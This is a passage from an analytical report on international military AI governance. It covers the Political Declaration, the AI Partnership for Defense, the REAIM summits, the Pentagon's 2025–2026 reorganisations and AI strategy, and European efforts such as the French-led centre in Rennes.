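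The wording is loose. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", as in "appropriate care" and "appropriate safeguards", and each endorsing state decides what that means. Steene and Jenks reply that the safeguards should depend on how bad a failure would be. This is reasonable for a text that covers both payroll systems and missiles, because a testing standard strict enough for missiles would be excessive for payroll, but it doesn't explain why the Declaration sets no minimum for weapons alone.

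Defenders of the Declaration's voluntary form argue that it is what governments will currently accept. A State Department official told reporters before the March meeting that the aim was a system to "keep states focused on the issue of responsible AI". CNAS also saw the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, but urged the United States to seek agreement on the nuclear provisions it had removed.

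*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) gives a more developed defence of voluntary measures in general. It points out that such measures need little trust to begin with and can still make states more predictable. Its best example is Russia, which kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, under a Cold War arrangement. The paper suggests that the Declaration's endorsers could exchange the results of safety tests on AI models, which would show how a model behaves without revealing how its developers built it.

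But the Russian example involves a specific action, and one side can notice if the other stops taking it. Most of the Declaration's measures are harder to observe. An outsider can't easily tell whether a navy has taken "appropriate care", so the endorsement alone provides little reassurance. Exchanging test results would help more, but there is no public evidence that the endorsers ever did so. Shoker and colleagues also concede that states can revoke voluntary measures, which mattered a good deal after 2024.

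### How the two bodies compare

| | The Partnership | The Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Sixteen countries since May 2021 | Almost 60 endorsers by October 2024 |
| Lead department | Pentagon, through the JAIC and then the CDAO | State Department |
| Publicity | Confidential discussions and short announcements | A published text and a promise to report on implementation |
| Purpose | To compare how defence ministries adopt AI | To build international support for norms on its military use |

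The Declaration sets out what responsible use requires, and the Partnership is better suited to working out how to meet those requirements. A defence ministry that has publicly promised rigorous testing may want a private place to admit that it doesn't know how to test a particular system. This difference in purpose probably also explains much of the difference in size, since a government can endorse the Declaration's ten measures without having any military AI to discuss.

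Fourteen of the Partnership's sixteen members, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration as of the November 2023 list. The exceptions were Israel and Norway.

Israel's absence was more conspicuous because it was at war in Gaza. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* names that war and the one in Ukraine as conflicts where new AI tools are already in use. Israel had still not endorsed the declaration when the endorsers prepared to meet in March 2024, but by October DefenseScoop had named it among the newer endorsers, based on archived web pages. It therefore seems to have joined between those months. Norway's position is less clear, because DefenseScoop did not mention it but gave only five examples of new endorsers.

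### Did the Partnership prepare the ground?

The documented links between the Partnership and the Declaration are fairly limited. The day after the Partnership met at the forum, Hicks gave a speech there that listed the Declaration's growth among achievements to which the CDAO had contributed. Her job also connected the two, because she was the second most senior official in the department that ran the Partnership and was publicly promoting the Declaration. Steene, however, worked in the Pentagon's policy office, not the CDAO. Steene and Jenks credit unnamed "allies and partners" with helping on the Declaration but never mention the Partnership.

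The Partnership may have prepared its members to endorse the Declaration, though this is an inference. They had been discussing the Pentagon's principles since 2020, the Declaration reuses much of the principles' wording, and nearly all of the members endorsed it.

The list of endorsers only weakly supports this. By November 2023, 29 of NATO's 31 members had endorsed the Declaration, a slightly higher proportion than among Partnership members. Most NATO countries had never attended a Partnership meeting. NATO had adopted its own principles for responsible AI in 2021, and its principle on bias closely resembles the Declaration's. Being a close American ally seems to explain the endorsements about as well as belonging to the Partnership does.

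The timing also gives the inference little support. If years of discussion had produced a consensus, one might expect at least a few members to have signed the first version in February 2023, but none did so publicly. Norway co-hosted a Partnership meeting that June and was still not on the list in November. The Partnership may have made the text more familiar to some defence ministries, or helped American officials learn what allies would accept, but the evidence from the negotiations needed to show this is not public.

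### The Declaration since January 2025

The United States does not seem to have convened the endorsers since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before that summit in February 2026, reports that the Declaration's process had held one plenary and set up its working groups, then stopped with the change of administration. Horowitz and Kahn, writing just after the summit, likewise describe the Declaration's work on helping other militaries build expertise as "previously done" and suggest that REAIM could take it over.

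Hicks's figure of almost 60 endorsers is the last official count, and no government seems to have announced since then that it was joining or leaving. The United States has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement. The declaration therefore still stands, but the regular dialogue meant to put it into practice has lost its organiser. A serious weakness of the voluntary form is that the endorsers had no secretariat or treaty schedule to keep them meeting when one government lost interest.

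The United States also stepped back from REAIM. It had endorsed the outcome documents of the 2023 and 2024 summits, while China endorsed only the first, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, neither country endorsed the "Pathways to Action" document, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

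Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 countries, still fewer than the more than 60 that backed the 2024 document.

Thirteen of the Partnership's sixteen members, including Norway, are on the Spanish list of countries that endorsed the 2026 statement on responsible military AI. The United States, Israel and Estonia are not. Estonia's reasons are unclear, though delegates told reporters that some countries hesitated to sign because they were unsure where relations between the United States and Europe were heading. Most of the Partnership's members had followed the United States in endorsing an earlier statement in 2023.

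American policy had changed well before the summit. In October 2025 the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members still met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the discussions that the resolution had proposed.

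The United States still supports some voluntary rules. In November 2026 it opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and asked for five years to develop non-binding guidelines instead, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). The Declaration, backed by nearly 60 governments, already offers non-binding guidelines that cover such weapons, but the United States does not seem to have announced any plan to revive it.

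## The Partnership since 2025

The Partnership's eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, is the most recent on public record. It lasted one day, like the tenth. Douglas Matty, who by then headed the CDAO, opened it. Plumb had called for more members the previous October, but the CDAO still counted sixteen.

### From responsible AI to use cases

The theme was "AI Use Cases: From Identification to Impact". A use case is a specific job for AI, such as recognising ships in camera footage. Speakers from several countries described what had gone well and badly with mission autonomy, software that lets a drone or other vehicle carry out a task with little human control. They also covered how to put prototypes into practical use. The agenda seems to fit Stanley-Lockman's expectation that the forum would take up more concrete topics as it developed. But the CDAO didn't name the use cases or the countries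 that presented them, so outsiders can't tell how concrete the presentations were.

Eight months earlier, responsible AI had been the theme of the meeting, and Plumb had argued that militaries could adopt AI both rapidly and responsibly. Matty told the delegations that the question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" they would adopt it. He still mentioned responsibility but listed speed first. That word order is weak evidence of a change in policy. The change of theme is better evidence, although the forum picks a new theme each time and would have moved on from responsible AI anyway.

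The announcement also lists AI ethics first among the topics the forum covers. This is weak evidence of what the delegations discussed in June, because the CDAO had used almost the same sentence two years earlier. The list again omits command and control, which the office had added in April 2024. The only new claim is that the forum has come to "advance AI-enabled interoperability", and the CDAO gives no example of this.

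### No record of a twelfth meeting

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a twelfth meeting or of a date for one. In September 2026, the CDAO's newsroom page showed the office's leaders at an Amazon Web Services summit and the World Defense Show, but listed no Partnership meeting. The CDAO's timeline of its own history includes the JAIC but not the Partnership.

This doesn't show that the forum has ended, because the sixth and eighth meetings left no public record either. Outsiders know of them mainly because the next announcements skipped a number. But more than 17 months have passed since June 2025. The longest previous gap between documented meetings was 15 months, from March 2022 to June 2023, and an unrecorded meeting took place during it. At the earlier pace of about one meeting every six months, at least two more would have been due by now. Either meetings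 have become much less frequent or the organisers have stopped announcing them.

### The host office moves down a level

The CDAO published its account of the eleventh meeting on 13 August 2025, seven weeks after the event. The next day Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary, and Hicks had intended that arrangement to give it more influence.

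The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought the armed forces would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority", whatever Feinberg had intended. Supporters replied that putting research and deployment under one official would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. A defence official told MeriTalk that the change would not add layers of review.

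The critics have a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this had impeded its influence. Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the defense secretary. But the worry that the Pentagon would neglect AI looks less justified now, given how much its leaders demanded of the CDAO in 2026. Shanahan was milder about a further reorganisation that January, telling Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale but predicted friction between offices with overlapping jobs.

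The loss of staff may matter more to the Partnership than the reporting line. MeriTalk described a wave of departures among the CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff from the start of the second Trump administration. The forum has no secretariat of its own, so it depends on staff at the host office having time to organise it.

Responsible AI had especially few staff. The Pentagon office that oversees it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The figure comes from an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the CDAO fix the staffing shortage and decide how often its internal forum on responsible AI should meet. An office that had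 not set a meeting schedule for its own department's forum probably had little capacity to run a similar discussion for fifteen others.

Getting data in order, the basic subject of the Partnership's early meetings, was still a concern for the Pentagon in 2026. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the Pentagon's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Culberson told allies much the same in 2021.

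### What the January 2026 strategy asks for

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a six-page AI strategy under the name Department of War (2026), which the Pentagon had used as a secondary name since September 2025. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including drone swarms and AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

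Hegseth covers responsible AI in one paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He directs the department to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". The paragraph doesn't mention testing, the ability to switch a system off, or bias in targeting, all of which the Pentagon's five ethical principles cover.

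Hegseth did not repeal those principles, and in October GAO still described responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing them. But he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he counted testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The principles rest on a 2020 memorandum, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them.

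"Any lawful use" raises the old problem of legal interoperability in a new form. If the law is the main limit on what a model may do, that limit depends on whose law applies. An ally could forbid its officers to act on a recommendation that only the American reading of the law permits, but it would have to know that the readings differed. The Partnership could usefully discuss such differences.

The 30-day target could cause trouble too. Suppose the two navies from the earlier example both use an American ship-recognition model, and one needs three months to test each new version at night and near the coast. They would often be running different versions, which might identify the same boat differently. But Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular systems with documented interfaces, so that other suppliers can connect to them without the original contractor's help. He wanted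 to replace parts quickly, though open interfaces would also make it easier to connect an ally's system.

In its only sentence about allies, the strategy says the department will "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights" of allies and partners in support of shared objectives. This treats allies mainly as contributors to an American effort. The strategy does not mention the Partnership or any other body where allies might compare their approaches.

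### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. An executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the renaming doesn't mark a technical advance.

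In a release reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon promises that existing "defense partnerships" will continue uninterrupted. That might include the AI Partnership for Defense, but the phrase appears in a list with programmes and industry solicitations and could just as well mean partnerships with companies. Cameron Stanley, who now leads the office, described its mission as using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve "decisive military superiority".

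The office also became harder to follow from outside. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that a redesign of its website had removed basic details of its priorities and structure. The leadership page named only Stanley and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control. Since the Pentagon would not discuss even that programme's leadership, readers can infer very little from its silence about a small international forum.

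### Britain's bilateral deals

Several members also work together outside the Partnership. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a partnership on AI and autonomy. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that it brings together the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the CDAO. The two bodies are to work on trusted, interoperable systems that can operate across areas such as sea lanes and airspace, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

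Two named teams with a shared problem to solve have an advantage over a discussion forum. They will have to agree on data formats and tests for a particular system, and they will find out fairly soon if their choices are incompatible. Two governments can also share secrets more easily than sixteen. The other fourteen members don't benefit directly, and common practices that suit Britain and the United States may not suit Japan or Estonia.

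Britain had also signed an AI agreement with Ukraine that August, described in the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). The agreement gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and the two countries plan to develop new military technology together. Ukraine has never belonged to the Partnership, but unlike most members, it has recent experience of using AI in a major war.

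### The French-led centre in Rennes

The closest competitor to the Partnership is the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence, which France announced on 12 November 2026. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden said they intended to join at a conference in Rennes a week later. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) quotes the French defence ministry as saying the centre will build a community to share best practices and "accelerate AI readiness". The Partnership's organisers have described their forum in nearly the same words. France, Germany and Sweden belong to both groups, but Italy and Poland never joined the Partnership.

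The main difference is that the centre will have a permanent staff. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) reports at least 34 people, half of them French. They will work on common methods for evaluating military AI systems, so that one country's forces can judge how far to trust a tool that another country uses. They won't build the systems themselves. A permanent team could write a test procedure for something like the two navies' shared model and keep revising it.

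The centre has already tried a practical task. In mid-November, eight teams, three of them foreign, met in Rennes to find ways of using military maps to improve logistics.

So far, the four countries have only declared an intention. The participants still have to draft the founding texts, and they plan to formalise their commitments in March 2027. France hopes the centre will be fully operational later that year. France originally proposed it as one of NATO's centres of excellence, which member countries fund and NATO accredits, but NATO has frozen the creation of new ones, so France decided to go ahead and seek accreditation later. Britain, Germany and Italy had backed the plan by October, despite early resistance from the United States, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026).

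### Should allies rely on American AI?

These arrangements reflect a disagreement about how much allies should depend on the United States. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States. This applies especially to advanced models, which it says European forces will need to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. Europe would therefore have to build its own complete AI industry. The position is notable for an Estonian think tank, since Estonia was a founding member of the Partnership and has usually stayed close to the United States on defence.

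In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) takes a more moderate position on Britain. He accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology and that buying it means losing some sovereignty, but he thinks Britain can develop its own capabilities without giving up the alliance.

A November 2025 article in Breaking Defense made the opposite case, for American-led cooperation based on interoperable systems, shared models and common standards. Forces that use the same model have fewer differences to reconcile, and few allies could afford to develop an advanced one alone. The German Marshall Fund (2026) also favours faster transatlantic cooperation. It expects this to give each side access to equipment it lacks and help both mass-produce cheap weapons. It notes that American defence startups raised $14.2 billion in equity in 2025, almost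 three times the previous year's total. Europe would have to compete with that investment if it followed ICDS's advice.

The two camps disagree more about sharing models than about sharing standards. A European model that met a common standard could work alongside an American one, so an ally could support shared standards and still want its own supplier. Sharing models is harder to reconcile with independence, because the shared models would mostly be American. The January strategy probably strengthened the European argument, because it does not guarantee allies a say in how the Pentagon tests or updates its models. An ally that relied on those models would have to accept the Pentagon's decisions or fall behind.

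The Partnership brings Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea together with the Europeans, whose own independence and centre in Rennes do little for those four countries. It still has basic work to do. In October 2026, Warner and Romansky argued in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that armed forces still lack a common way to talk about military AI, both within countries and between them. A forum is well suited to agreeing on vocabulary, which requires no shared secrets and very little money. The Partnership's host made this task slightly harder that autumn when it started calling the whole subject "Super Intelligence".
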